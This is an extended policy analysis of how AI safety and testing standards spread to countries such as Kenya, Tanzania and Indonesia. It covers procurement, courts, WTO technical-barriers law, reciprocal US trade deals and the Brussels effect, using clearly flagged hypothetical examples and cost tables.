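Governments can require a standard in a contract even when no law requires it. Kenya's procurement act directs public bodies to base technical requirements on national or international standards where appropriate. A county hospital that wants to buy a chatbot for sorting patients could put Kenya's adopted guidance on AI quality into the tender and require bidders to submit test results. Since the act also accepts international standards, the hospital could have cited the international text before Kenya adopted it. Adoption mainly makes the requirement easier to find and to defend if a losing bidder complains.

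Japan's Digital Agency has gone further by giving ministries a common procedure for buying and using generative AI. Its guideline, first issued in May 2025, includes check sheets for procurement and contracts, which officials who have never bought an AI system can work through point by point. If every ministry asks for the same evidence, suppliers have a reason to prepare it once and keep it ready, even though Japan's AI law does not require them to.

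Such a requirement binds whoever signs the contract, often a local company that builds a product on a foreign model. The model's developer is bound only if it sells to the government directly or accepts matching terms in its contract with the local company. Japan's government is a large enough customer to negotiate this, but a county hospital probably isn't. Purchasing rules also cover only what the state buys, so they don't protect someone who uses the same chatbot at home.

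### Guidance to banks

Suppose a Kenyan bank wants a chatbot that answers questions about loans. It hires a Nairobi software company, which rents a model from a developer in California. The Central Bank of Kenya could issue guidance that banks should test such systems, with a Kenyan standard as one acceptable method. It would not need an AI law to do this, because it already supervises how banks manage risk, and its guidelines cover outsourced work.

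The bank could then require the software company to run the tests. But the software company is one of the developer's many small customers and usually has to accept the developer's standard terms. It can test the finished chatbot, but it lacks the bargaining power to pass the duty on to the developer by requiring a new evaluation or the results of an old one.

Even so, testing the finished chatbot could protect customers from many ordinary failures, such as a wrong interest rate or an answer that changes when the customer writes in Swahili. Because these failures depend on the bank's data and instructions as well as on the model, the bank and its supplier are well placed to find them. But they would struggle to tell whether the model has dangerous capabilities that no bank customer would ask about.

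### Consumer law

General consumer law also applies to AI. Kenya's constitution, for example, gives consumers a right to goods and services of reasonable quality. A regulator or judge deciding what "reasonable" means for a chatbot could look to a national standard.

A US case shows how a regulator can act on AI without an AI law. In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission acted against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain whose facial recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. The commission relied on a general ban on unfair business practices. It alleged, among other things, that Rite Aid had not tested or asked about the system's accuracy before using it. The company accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance.

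In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay about 800 Canadian dollars in compensation to a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement discounts. The airline argued that it was not responsible for what the chatbot told people. The tribunal disagreed and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate.

Both cases were against the company that used the system, not the one that built it, and neither depended on an AI standard. Rite Aid had done so little testing that the problem was obvious without one. A standard would be more useful where a company had done some testing and the question was whether it had done enough.

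### Standards as evidence in court

English courts, like the American court in the playground case, treat voluntary standards as evidence of reasonable care. This matters in Kenya and many other former British colonies, where judges often find English decisions persuasive. In *Ward v Ritz Hotel* (1992), a man had fallen over a balcony railing that was lower than a British Standard recommended. The Court of Appeal held that the standard was strong evidence of what a careful hotel would have done, even though it did not bind the hotel.

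A code can also protect a defendant. *Baker v Quantum Clothing* (2011) concerned workers in English knitting factories who had lost some of their hearing. A 1972 government code set a limit of 90 decibels, and the workers had been exposed to slightly less. The UK Supreme Court decided by three votes to two that an ordinary employer could reasonably rely on the code for most of the period in question.

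Both judgments depended on a measurement, the height of a railing or the level of noise. Kenya's draft code contains no comparable measurement for AI. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it could help in a case against a company that did no testing or kept no records, but expert witnesses would have to argue about how many dangerous answers are too many.

A judge could treat an unfinished draft of the code as a sign of what Kenyan experts thought sensible in 2024, but would probably give it less weight than a declared standard.

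Most claims of this kind would be against a local clinic, bank or employer, because the injured person dealt with it directly and it has assets in the country. A foreign developer is harder to sue. Its terms of use may require disputes to go to a court in California, and even a claimant who wins at home may have to start new proceedings abroad to collect.

Local courts can sometimes hear cases against foreign companies, however. In April 2025 Kenya's High Court in Nairobi ruled that it could hear a case against Meta, the American owner of Facebook, over claims that the platform's algorithm had promoted hateful posts during the war in northern Ethiopia. One claimant's father, a professor, was murdered after Facebook posts targeted him. The claimants still had to prove that Meta had done something wrong.

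## What trade law requires, and of whom

Trade agreements bind governments, not companies, so a patient in Nairobi cannot use one to sue a developer in California. But a government that writes its own rule for AI products may have to defend the rule against challenges from governments whose companies export those products. The main treaty on the subject also requires governments to base such rules on international standards where suitable ones exist.

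That treaty is the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (the TBT Agreement). It took effect with the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 1995 and binds all 166 WTO members. Only governments can enforce it. One member complains about another's rule, a panel of trade experts decides, and a member that loses and keeps its rule may face higher tariffs from the winner.

### One testing rule under the TBT Agreement

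Suppose Tanzania wants to regulate handheld devices that tell nurses what dose of a drug to give. Each device contains an AI model and works without an internet connection. An invented ISO and IEC standard, Standard 500:2027, covers these devices. It has 200 test questions in one language and sets no pass mark. Tanzania drafts a rule that would require manufacturers to run the standard's questions once in English and once in Swahili. The rule would ban the sale of any device that gives more than two dangerous answers in either run. The United States, where one manufacturer is based, objects to the draft.

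Whether the TBT Agreement applies depends on the kind of rule. Tanzania's is a technical regulation, because sellers must comply and the limit on dangerous answers sets a product characteristic. The duty to run the test is, strictly speaking, a "conformity assessment procedure", which Article 5.4 subjects to a similar requirement. If the health ministry had put the same test into a contract for its own hospitals, the agreement would not apply, because it excludes specifications for government purchases.

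Under Article 2.4, Tanzania must then look for "relevant international standards" that exist or whose "completion is imminent". Standard 500 exists and covers the same devices. The timing could be harder to judge with real AI documents. By August 2026, ISO/IEC 42119-3, on verification and validation, was probably close to completion. The part on testing chatbots was not, so other countries could hardly blame a government for writing a chatbot rule without it.

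Tanzania also has to use the standard "as a basis" for its rule. It kept the standard's questions and added a language and a pass mark, which probably meets that requirement. If it had dropped the questions and asked local doctors to try each device for a week, it would have had to justify departing from the standard.

Article 2.4 lets a government depart from a standard that would be "ineffective or inappropriate" for its aim. Tanzania could argue that a test in English cannot find mistakes the device makes in Swahili, the language many nurses would use. Language is not among the article's examples, which are climate, geography and "fundamental technological problems", but the words "for instance" leave the list open. *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law* (da Fonseca Azevedo, 2024) reports that WTO judges had not yet interpreted the example about technology by 2024.

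Under Article 2.5, if a government's rule closely follows a standard, WTO judges will presume that the rule is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade, although the complaining country can try to prove otherwise. The rule has to follow the standard more closely than under Article 2.4. As da Fonseca Azevedo explains, the panel in *Australia–Tobacco Plain Packaging* held that a rule must be "in accordance with" the standard, and that the government claiming the presumption has to show that it meets the conditions.

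Tanzania might therefore lose the presumption because of its additions. To win the case, the United States would still have to show that the rule restricts trade more than necessary, for example because 50 questions in Swahili would protect patients just as well as 200.

The presumption also applies only to rules with certain aims: national security, preventing deception, protecting health or safety, and protecting animals, plants or the environment. Tanzania's rule is about health, so it qualifies. A rule requiring that hiring software be tested for racial bias fits none of these aims well, although fairness is one of the main reasons governments regulate AI. Such a rule could still be lawful, but the government would have to defend it without the presumption.

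Finally, under Article 12.4, other members accept that developing countries "should not be expected" to use international standards that do not suit their "development, financial and trade needs". If the 2030 edition of Standard 500 requires 1,000 questions and an expensive laboratory, Tanzania could keep a cheaper test. But the article concerns only the use of standards, so it would not excuse a rule that favoured Tanzanian manufacturers over foreign ones.

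If a draft rule may significantly affect trade, and either departs from international standards or has no relevant standard to follow, the government must also notify the WTO and give other members time to comment. This can be the most demanding requirement for a small ministry, which may have two officials to answer detailed objections from several governments and their companies.

### No rule, no duty

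All of these steps follow from Tanzania's decision to regulate. Article 2.4 begins "Where technical regulations are required", and *Trade Rules for Industry 4.0* (2021), a chapter on the TBT Agreement and new technology, also says the agreement becomes relevant once a member has decided to regulate.

If Tanzania had no rule on dosing devices, the publication of Standard 500 would change nothing there. Manufacturers could still sell untested devices legally. The United States would have no grounds for complaint, since nobody would be blocking its exports. No other member could demand that Tanzania protect its patients, because the TBT Agreement limits how governments regulate but sets no minimum level of safety.

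The same is true of national standards bodies. An annex to the agreement requires those that follow its code of good practice to base their standards on international ones. This requirement applied to Kenya's draft code of practice on AI, which Kenya notified to the WTO. But the annex does not oblige a body to write an AI standard.

Trade law can change the content of a rule that a country already wants, for better or worse. A ministry with little expertise may adopt a good international test because that choice is easy to defend, while another may drop a useful local test because it fears a dispute. Wijkstrom and McDaniels (2013), who worked at the WTO, describe a duty to use international standards that leaves governments some choice over which standard to use and how.

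### What two disputes about fish decided

Most of what lawyers know about Article 2.4 comes from disputes over food. In *EC–Sardines* (2002), Peru challenged a European regulation that reserved the name "sardines" on tins for one species, found mainly in the Mediterranean and the eastern Atlantic. Peru exported a Pacific species. The international standard, from the UN-backed Codex Alimentarius Commission, allowed sellers to call that fish a sardine if they added a word such as "Pacific".

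The EU argued that the Codex standard was not relevant, because the EU regulation dealt with only one species and the standard covered many. The Appellate Body, which hears appeals from WTO panels, disagreed because the standard also covered the European species, and the regulation affected the others by denying them the name. By the same reasoning, a broad ISO/IEC document on testing AI could be relevant to a narrow rule on dosing devices.

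The Appellate Body also held that a standard is a "basis" for a rule only if there is "a very strong and very close relationship" between them. A rule that contradicts the standard fails that test. The European regulation did so by banning a name that the standard allowed, while Tanzania's second language only adds to Standard 500.

The pass mark is more difficult, because the United States could argue that the drafters deliberately left it to manufacturers and that a government limit contradicts their choice. Many real AI standards, including ISO/IEC 42001, would raise this problem. A standard without a limit probably does not forbid one, but *EC–Sardines* does not settle the point.

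The ruling on the burden of proof helps governments that regulate. The panel had required the EU to prove that the Codex standard was ineffective or inappropriate. The Appellate Body reversed this and held that Peru had to prove the standard was effective and appropriate. Peru did so, partly because consumers in most EU countries had not always connected the name with a single species. The United States would find it harder to show that a test in English protects patients whose nurses type in Swahili.

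A later panel accepted a comparable excuse in *US–COOL* (2011). The United States required meat labels to show shoppers where an animal was born, raised and slaughtered. Labels under the international standard gave only the country of processing, so the panel found that the standard could not achieve the American aim.

In *US–Tuna II* (2012), the WTO's Appellate Body held that a standardising body counts as international only if it is open to the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members. Mexico had challenged American rules for "dolphin-safe" labels on tuna, arguing that the United States should have used the definition from an international agreement on protecting dolphins. New countries could join that agreement only by invitation, and existing members had to agree on each invitation. As da Fonseca Azevedo notes, an invitation would be acceptable only if it followed automatically once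 a country had expressed interest.

The Appellate Body also treated the American labelling rules as a technical regulation, although shops could sell tuna without the label. Anyone making a claim about dolphin safety had to meet the American conditions. The TBT Agreement might therefore apply to a country that lets companies sell uncertified AI products but controls every use of the words "safe AI".

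These rulings are harder to enforce today. The Appellate Body has had too few members to hear cases since December 2019, so a government that loses before a panel can often stall the result by appealing. Some WTO members have agreed to use arbitration with each other instead.

### Which AI documents count as international standards

In *US–Tuna II* the Appellate Body relied on six principles that the WTO's TBT Committee, on which all members sit, had adopted in 2000. McDaniels, Molina and Wijkström (2018), in *How Does the Regular Work of WTO Influence Regional Trade Agreements?*, called them "arguably the most important decision taken by the TBT Committee" in more than twenty years. Locks (2023), in *Digital trade in the WTO TBT Committee*, summarises them roughly as follows:

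- Transparency: outsiders can see proposals and have enough time to comment.
- Openness: all WTO members may take part at every level of the work.
- Impartiality and consensus: the process favours no country, region or supplier.
- Effectiveness and relevance: the standard meets real needs and does not harm competition or innovation.
- Coherence: the body avoids duplicating other international standards.
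- Development dimension: the body takes account of developing countries' constraints and helps them participate.

The TBT Agreement does not list approved standards bodies, unlike the WTO's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health. da Fonseca Azevedo points out that this lets governments pick the body that suits them. Weiss (2016), writing for the American standards publisher ASTM, argued that a standard is international because of the process behind it, not the name of the body. ASTM has an interest in that view, because it lets foreigners join and wants its own documents to count as international standards. But the view fits *US–Tuna II*, where the dolphin agreement did not qualify as international because of its admission rules.

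The table applies these tests to the main AI documents.

| Document | Who can take part | Would it count under Article 2.4? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42119 series on testing | National standards bodies from any country | Probably, for parts that are finished or nearly so |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | National standards bodies from any country | It is international, but its relevance to a product rule is doubtful |
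| EN 18286 | Standards bodies from Europe and some neighbours | No |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | A US agency decides, and anyone may comment | Probably not |

ISO and IEC pass the openness test because any country's standards body may apply to join. Most developing countries are absent from the AI committee, but the decision in *US–Tuna II* depended mainly on the right to take part. Their absence could still matter in a close case, because the Appellate Body said that the more countries take part in developing a standard, the more likely the body's work is to be "recognised", which the agreement also requires. A developing country defending its own test could add that the committee had neglected the development dimension. That argument would be new, and a panel might prefer to address the matter under Article 12.4.

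ISO/IEC 42001 applies to organisations, while a limit on a dosing device's errors applies to a product, so Tanzania could reasonably say that no part of 42001 is relevant to that limit. A rule requiring every AI company to keep risk records would be closer to 42001, but might not be a product rule.

EN 18286 and other purely European standards fail the openness test, so no country breaks Article 2.4 by ignoring them. If a European standard repeats an ISO/IEC text, Article 2.4 applies to the ISO/IEC original. NIST's framework probably fails the test too, because one country's government controls it.

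Governments have tried to settle some of these questions in regional trade agreements. McDaniels and colleagues examined 260 of these agreements to see how far negotiators had taken up the six principles, and found two main approaches. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada directs its parties to apply the principles, which allows bodies like ASTM to qualify as international. The EU's agreement with Japan instead lists international bodies by name, including ISO, IEC and the ITU. An AI test from an open American organisation would therefore be more likely to count as an international standard under the first agreement than under the second.

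### Is a model offered online a good or a service?

The TBT Agreement covers goods, but most people use AI through a website or app while the model runs on a computer abroad. If Tanzania's nurses used a dosing chatbot on their phones instead of a handheld device, Article 2.4 might not apply.

The case for calling the chatbot a service is strong. The customer pays for processing and never receives a copy of the model, and the provider can change the model at any time. The WTO's Appellate Body has also treated electronic supply as a service. In *China–Publications and Audiovisual Products* (2009), it held that China's commitment on services for distributing sound recordings included distribution over the internet.

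It is less clear which treaties cover a model that a hospital downloads and runs on its own computer. The model resembles software on a disc, which customs officers treat as a good, and it would be odd if different treaties applied depending on whether it arrived on a disc or by download. But WTO members have argued about downloads since the 1990s, and according to da Fonseca Azevedo they still had no agreement in 2024 on how the existing treaties apply to digital products.

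Many regulations cover both. Locks reports that the EU's notification of its draft AI Act described systems "embedded or not into physical products". This suggests that the EU was willing to discuss the whole Act in the TBT Committee, but it does not settle whether the agreement applies to all of it. *Artificial Intelligence and Trade* (Benifei, 2026) distinguishes by function: the TBT Agreement is relevant to AI in goods and to software that is part of a product's compliance, while cloud services and similar trade fall mainly under the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS). Benifei is a member of the European Parliament and wrote the paper for a conference of legislators.

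The GATS rule on standards, in Article VI, is much weaker. It does not require a country to base its rules on international standards. It applies only to the kinds of service that the country has promised to open, and many poorer countries have promised little. For those services, a technical standard must not undermine the promise through requirements that are unclear or unnecessarily burdensome, and that nobody could reasonably have expected when the country made the promise. In judging whether the country has complied, WTO members must take account of international standards that it applies.

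Standards therefore work mainly as a defence under the GATS. If Tanzania had opened the relevant service and applied Standard 500 to online chatbots, it could cite the standard if another government complained. If it wrote its own test instead, nobody could object merely because Standard 500 existed.

About 70 WTO members have since accepted extra rules on services regulation, concluded in 2021. These rules encourage authorities to use technical standards developed through open and transparent processes, but still do not require any particular standard. The classification makes no difference to a country with no AI rule, since neither treaty would require it to write one.

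### Notifications and complaints about AI rules

Much of the TBT Agreement's influence comes from discussions before a formal dispute. Da Fonseca Azevedo searched the WTO's notification database and sorted 3,676 results by hand. She estimates that by July 2024, members had notified about 500 measures on digital products, including drones, medical software and AI. They had also raised 51 "specific trade concerns", objections one member puts to another in the committee. She warns that the sorting may contain errors, and most of the measures were not mainly about AI.

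The EU, for example, notified its draft AI Act in November 2021. In March 2022 China objected that the definition of an AI system was too broad and asked the EU to remove the authorities' power to see source code. The EU replied that it wanted a definition that would last as technology changed, and that authorities would have to give reasons before seeing any code. China later questioned the conformity assessment procedures and the size of the fines. The final Act uses a definition close to one from the OECD, but European legislators had their own reasons to change the draft definition, so China's influence is hard to measure.

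This process is useful even to countries without AI laws. Kenya, for example, can comment on a European draft before it becomes law. da Fonseca Azevedo (2025), in *From Transparency to Standards*, describes the TBT Committee as a unique forum for this kind of early peer review. But commenting requires someone to read the drafts, and the eight especially active members she named in 2024 include no African country. They are the United States, Brazil, the EU, China, Mexico, Malaysia, South Korea and Japan.

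The committee held its 100th meeting on 10–13 November 2026. According to the WTO's *Director-General praises work of Technical Barriers to Trade Committee at 100th meeting* (2026), members discussed 79 trade concerns across all subjects. They also held a session on how standards are developed, where speakers raised developing countries' lack of money and technical expertise. The emerging topics on the programme included 3D printing and interoperable data standards. The committee took up AI earlier, in a session on intangible digital products scheduled for June 2023.

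### AI clauses in digital trade agreements

Some governments have gone further in smaller groups. Da Fonseca Azevedo lists five agreements with provisions specifically on AI. Singapore is a party to four of them: separate agreements with Australia, the United Kingdom and South Korea, and the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement with Chile and New Zealand. The fifth is the trade agreement between the United Kingdom and New Zealand. All five are in force.

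The AI clauses in these digital trade agreements are weak. The parties to the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement "shall endeavour to promote" ethical and governance frameworks for the safe and responsible use of AI. A government could probably comply by setting up a working group, even if it did nothing more. The agreement between the United Kingdom and Singapore is the most comprehensive, according to da Fonseca Azevedo, and covers technical standards, transparency in algorithms and joint testing. That could lead to shared methods, but the clauses impose no duty on AI developers.

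A much larger group, with 67 participants, has reached an agreement on electronic commerce. They want to add it to the WTO's rules but have not obtained the required consent of all members. In 2026 they announced interim arrangements to apply it among themselves. Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026) reports that the United States told other members in July that the deal was not a WTO agreement. The participants circulated written answers to India's questions in September.

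Even if the dispute is resolved, the agreement will do little for AI standards. The text negotiators settled in 2024 covers matters such as electronic signatures, invoices and consumer protection. They could not agree on source code or cross-border data, the two subjects that matter most to AI companies.

### The American reciprocal trade deals

The strongest clauses on standards are in agreements that the United States has negotiated since 2025, after it raised tariffs on most of its trading partners. President Trump and Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, signed the *Malaysia – United States Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* on 26 October 2025. The *Indonesia – United States Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2026) followed in February and uses much of the same wording.

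Article 2.2 is almost identical in the two texts. Indonesia must admit American goods "without additional conformity assessment requirements" if they comply with "applicable U.S. or international standards", American technical regulations, or American or international assessment procedures. The article does not require the United States to accept Indonesian tests in return. JD Supra's *Trump Administration strikes trade agreements with four Southeast Asian countries* reports that Cambodia, like Malaysia, agreed to treat American assessment bodies no less favourably than its own.

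The word "or" makes this very different from the TBT Agreement. Indonesia has to accept an American standard even if it was not open to Indonesian experts and satisfies none of the six principles. NIST's framework would probably fail the test in *US–Tuna II*, but an exporter could at least argue that it is an "applicable" American standard.

For AI, the clause matters most when a model is built into a physical product. Indonesia must accept approval by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as "sufficient evidence" that an American-made medical device meets its own requirements. By 2025, the FDA had authorised more than 1,000 devices that use AI. Such a device might read chest X-rays but have been tested mostly on patients in the United States, where tuberculosis is rare. If it misses one case in ten, it will usually miss nobody in a group of 10,000 people with one case, but about ten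 people in a group of 10,000 Indonesians with 100 cases.

The agreement would also let in cars built to American safety standards and sold in the United States, along with whatever AI they contain. Indonesia could not add a border test for something the American standards leave out, such as how a driver-assistance system responds to Jakarta's motorcycles.

An online chatbot is probably not a "good", so Article 2.2 would not cover it. Other articles would, and here the two agreements differ.

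| | Malaysia | Indonesia |
|---|---|---|
| American digital services | No discrimination; a footnote affirms Malaysia's right to regulate in the public interest | No discrimination; no such footnote |
| Demanding source code or proprietary knowledge as a condition of doing business | Banned | Banned |
| Main exceptions to that ban | Specific investigations, public purchasing, critical infrastructure, financial supervision | Specific investigations, public purchasing |
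| Notice needed to leave the agreement | 180 days | 30 days |

A rule requiring every chatbot provider to pass a safety test would not obviously discriminate. American companies might complain that it affects mainly them, since they supply many of the leading models. The ban on discriminatory digital taxes expressly covers discrimination "in law or in fact", while the article on digital services does not contain those words. Indonesia could cite that difference to defend such a rule.

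The ban on demanding proprietary knowledge could be a bigger obstacle to safety testing. Suppose Indonesia wanted developers to hand over a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, before offering it to the public. The weights are almost certainly "proprietary knowledge". The exception for investigations covers "source code" and algorithms expressed in it, and weights are arguably neither. Indonesia could still test the model by asking it questions, as any customer can, but it might not get the deeper access that some evaluations need. Malaysia's central bank would be freer to demand that access, because there is an exception for financial supervision.

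### Are the American deals in force?

These agreements need more than signatures to take effect. Malaysia's takes effect 60 days after the two governments confirm in writing that they have completed their legal procedures, and Indonesia's after 90 days, unless the governments choose another date. Neither the Indonesian nor the Taiwanese agreement had a starting date in February 2026, when the American law firm Kelley Drye described them in *U.S. Signs Trade Deals with Taiwan and Indonesia*.

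On 7 October 2026, Antara News' *Indonesia eyes stronger US trade ties through reciprocal trade deal* (2026) still called the Indonesian agreement "proposed". Even if the governments had exchanged their confirmations the next day, the normal waiting period would run into January 2027. Malaysia's text is best read as promises its government has signed, since the signature alone does not bring them into effect.

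An agreement can influence a government before taking effect. An Indonesian official drafting an AI testing rule in 2026 would know that her government had promised not to duplicate American checks, and might exempt imported devices to avoid trouble.

### Do these deals narrow developing countries' choices?

The case for the deals is that they save money. The US trade representative's *The United States and Malaysia Reach an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* presents the Malaysian deal as removing non-tariff barriers to American exports. Importing countries can benefit too. A manufacturer that has to repeat the same laboratory test in ten countries will pass on the cost or skip the smaller markets. If Indonesia has few people who can assess an AI medical device, relying on the FDA's reviewers may protect patients better than a slow or superficial local check.

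This argument is strongest when the American check is thorough and local conditions make little difference, as with electrical safety tests on a laptop. It is weaker for AI, because a model's performance can depend on the language it works in and the patients it is used on. The argument also assumes that there is an American check, but the Indonesia agreement forbids Indonesia to require authorisation for low-risk devices that the FDA does not review, so Indonesia would be accepting those devices without one.

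The terms are also lopsided. USTR announced that Malaysian goods would still face a 19% American tariff, apart from listed products. Both partners must contact Washington before signing a digital trade agreement with another country if that agreement "jeopardizes essential U.S. interests". If either signs a new trade agreement that jeopardizes those interests and talks fail, the United States may end the deal and restore its earlier tariff. That could make a government hesitate to agree on common AI tests with China or the EU.

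Under the agreements, each side may decide for itself that the other has broken the terms and act under its own law, after consultations where "practicable". No neutral panel settles disagreements. Peru could defeat the EU over sardines because judges applied the same rule to both. If Indonesia and the United States disagreed about whether a Bahasa Indonesia test was "additional", the United States would have the advantage because its economy is larger.

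The deals could also conflict with WTO law. The TBT Agreement requires a member to treat imports from one WTO country no less favourably than similar imports from another. If Indonesia waived a test for an American X-ray device but kept it for a Japanese one, Japan could complain. Indonesia might answer that the FDA had already checked the American device, but that answer would fail if the Japanese regulator had checked the Japanese device equally well. Indonesia could avoid the dispute by waiving the test for both, and the American deal would then have removed the test for everyone.

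Benifei proposes a middle course for AI trade generally, in which countries use compatible documents and audit methods and recognise equivalent results while keeping their own level of protection. For Indonesia, this could mean accepting the FDA's findings on a device's electronics and general accuracy but still requiring a short test on Indonesian patients. The present wording makes it hard for Indonesia to require such a test as a condition of entry, but it does not stop a private hospital in Jakarta from asking for one before buying.

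## Companies that apply one standard in every market

Some companies build every product to the strictest rules they face anywhere, because making one version is cheaper than making two. A European rule can then change what people in Indonesia buy, even though no Indonesian law or national standard mentions it. If the manufacturer already worked this way, the Jakarta hospital would have less reason to ask for its own test.

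### The Brussels effect

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, uses the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of strict EU rules to other markets. In *The European Union in a globalised world*, Bradford (2021) distinguishes two forms. In the de facto form, companies choose to follow EU rules in other markets. In the de jure form, foreign governments adopt similar rules, as South Korea did with parts of the AI Act. The de facto form requires no action by the other country's government, so it could extend AI standards to countries whose laws never cite them.

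Bradford gives five conditions for it:

1. The market is so large that few global companies can afford to leave it.
2. The regulator has the institutions and expertise to write and enforce rules.
3. Politicians want strict rules.
4. The rules apply to something that cannot easily move away. Consumers stay where they are, while capital can go to another country.
5. Companies find it impractical or unprofitable to make different versions for different markets, which Bradford calls non-divisibility.

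In her original article, *The Brussels Effect*, Bradford argued that other states and international institutions could do little to limit this power. The EU hopes to use it for AI. In a 2024 statement quoted in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, the Council of the EU said that the AI Act "can set a global standard". The EU still has about 450 million consumers, but it seems less willing to impose strict rules since it postponed the duties on high-risk systems. Most of the debate about AI concerns the fifth condition.

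A company may keep to one version of a product or policy for several reasons. Sometimes the law leaves no choice. Two global companies, for example, cannot merge in America and stay separate in Europe. Sometimes engineers have built a protection so deeply into a product that they can't easily remove it for one market. Often a second version is possible but costs more than it saves. A company may also not want customers outside Europe to learn that it protects Europeans better.

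The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, is a well-known example of the effect, but even there companies treated users outside Europe differently where they could. In 2018 Facebook offered its new privacy controls to users worldwide, but it also moved about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America from its Irish company's terms to those of its American company, which took them out of the GDPR's reach. A Kenyan could then change the same settings as a German, but could no longer rely on European law if Facebook ignored those settings.

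### When a second version pays

Suppose a company already has a product that meets the strict rule. It gains from making a second, less compliant version when:

> saving per market × number of markets is greater than the cost of keeping the second version

A company can save money and gain extra sales in a country by not meeting the strict rule there. But it then has to pay to build, test and maintain a second version, and to work out which customers should get it.

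Take an invented developer that sells a chatbot in the EU and in 100 countries without AI rules. The EU might require it to do any of the following:

- **Documentation.** The developer has to give business customers a full safety file and employ people to answer questions about it. In other countries it could send a two-page summary.
- **A filter at the point of use.** The filter checks questions and answers while people use the chatbot and blocks those about weapons. It takes computing power and annoys chemists whose legitimate questions it blocks. In other countries the developer could switch it off.
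- **Retraining.** The developer has to train the model without certain research on viruses. A second model trained on everything would sell slightly better to laboratories.

| Requirement | Yearly saving per country | Saving in 100 countries | Yearly cost of a second version | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | $50,000 | $5 million | $200,000 | Keeps two versions |
| Filter | $30,000 | $3 million | $1 million | Keeps two versions |
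| Retraining | $200,000 | $20 million | $60 million | Sells one model everywhere |

If the developer sold in only 20 other countries, it would leave the filter on everywhere, because switching it off would cost $1 million but save only $600,000. It would still send out the short summary, which pays for itself from the fifth country. The second model would not pay for itself until the 301st country, and there are only about 200 countries in the world.

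Real markets differ in size, so a company would add up the savings country by country instead of multiplying. A large market such as the United States could by itself justify a second version.

In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) explain that the cost of offering two versions of a product depends on when in development they "fork". A developer that has to collect different training data forks early and pays for nearly everything twice, while one that only has to add a notice that users are talking to a chatbot forks late and pays little extra. Tesla forked late when Europe tightened its rules on driver assistance, using a software update to limit Autopilot there and leaving its cars elsewhere unchanged.

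Human oversight is less likely to spread to other countries than a better-trained model. A company writes a piece of safety software once, but if a rule requires people to check a system's decisions, the company needs more of them in each new country. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a 2021 report that Facebook had between 15,000 and 35,000 content moderators. A company could save a lot of money by not hiring such people for its smaller markets.

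The table's result for retraining also depends on when in training the change happens. Suppose the developer can meet the EU's requirement with a short round of extra training at the end. It then still has the model from before that round, and might be able to test and run it for $5 million a year. Since the saving is $20 million, it would now keep both models.

Concern for its reputation can lead the developer to keep the filter on everywhere. If it expects bad publicity about its unfiltered chatbot to cost an average of $2.5 million a year, the total cost of offering that second version rises from $1 million to $3.5 million, which is more than the $3 million it saves.

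Before the EU had settled the AI Act's final text, Siegmann and Anderljung expected companies to sell some EU-compliant high-risk systems abroad, especially medical devices and some software for managing workers. They thought this less likely for credit scoring and government systems, because their suppliers more often work in a single region. Nobody can check these predictions properly yet, since the main duties on high-risk systems do not begin until December 2027.

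### Does the EU's code change the model or the paperwork?

The duties on general-purpose models began earlier, and two writers disagree about how far they will spread. Schwab and colleagues summarise both arguments.

Joel Christoph, a fellow at Harvard, argued in April 2026 that companies can vary AI compliance by country more easily than data protection. To comply with the GDPR, they had to rebuild the systems that stored and processed data, which left them little reason to run a weaker system elsewhere. An AI developer can sell the same model in every country and vary only the risk assessments and disclosures. It might give a German customer a full set of documents and a Ghanaian customer the minimum. Christoph makes an exception for the most advanced models, where safety requirements may eventually force changes to the model itself if the EU specifies those requirements early enough.

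M. V. Iradukunda, writing for the ILINA Program in October 2025, argued that the safety measures in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice all apply to the model rather than to the products built from it. Because customising a model for each market is expensive, the code would become a global baseline for the companies that sign it.

Both accept that a requirement spreads if it changes the model, so they disagree mainly about how much of the code does that. The code's examples of safety measures include cleaning the training data, training a model to refuse certain requests, and filtering its inputs and outputs. Cleaning the data changes the model for everyone. Refusal training probably does too, unless the developer keeps an earlier version on sale. But a developer can turn a filter on or off by country, so Iradukunda's claim is too broad.

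Christoph's argument also misses that some of the code's requirements are neither paperwork nor changes to the model. Signatories must protect their models against theft, and a company can't secure a model for Europeans while leaving the same files exposed to everyone else. They must also evaluate their models, and if an evaluation for the EU shows that a model can help someone design a weapon, the company knows that the copy it sells in Ghana can too. It could keep this from Ghanaian customers, but it would have a harder time explaining later why it had done nothing.

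*The EU's Real AI Leverage*, an earlier article by Christoph (2026), suggests how the paperwork might spread too. If the EU set a common format for evaluation summaries that regulators in Tokyo or Canberra could also use, sending everyone the same file might be cheaper than preparing five. In the table, a common format would reduce the saving per country until the short summary was no longer worthwhile. It would work best in countries that import AI, because those with their own AI industries may prefer a domestic system, but someone in the importing country would still have to ask for the file.

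Companies can't build to a requirement they don't understand. The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) found in September that many of the issues most important to AI providers were still unclear. Developers will keep training models in the meantime. The longer the EU takes to settle its requirements, the more of those models will need late changes, which are the easiest to limit to Europe.

### Who signed

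The European Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and many smaller firms. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta is not on the list, and neither is any Chinese company, including DeepSeek and Alibaba.

This is good coverage of the leading American developers, so if Iradukunda is right, the code should affect many of the chatbots people use in countries whose laws don't cite it. But signing is a way to show compliance with a European law. A signatory makes no promise to the Kenyan government, and a Kenyan customer cannot enforce the code.

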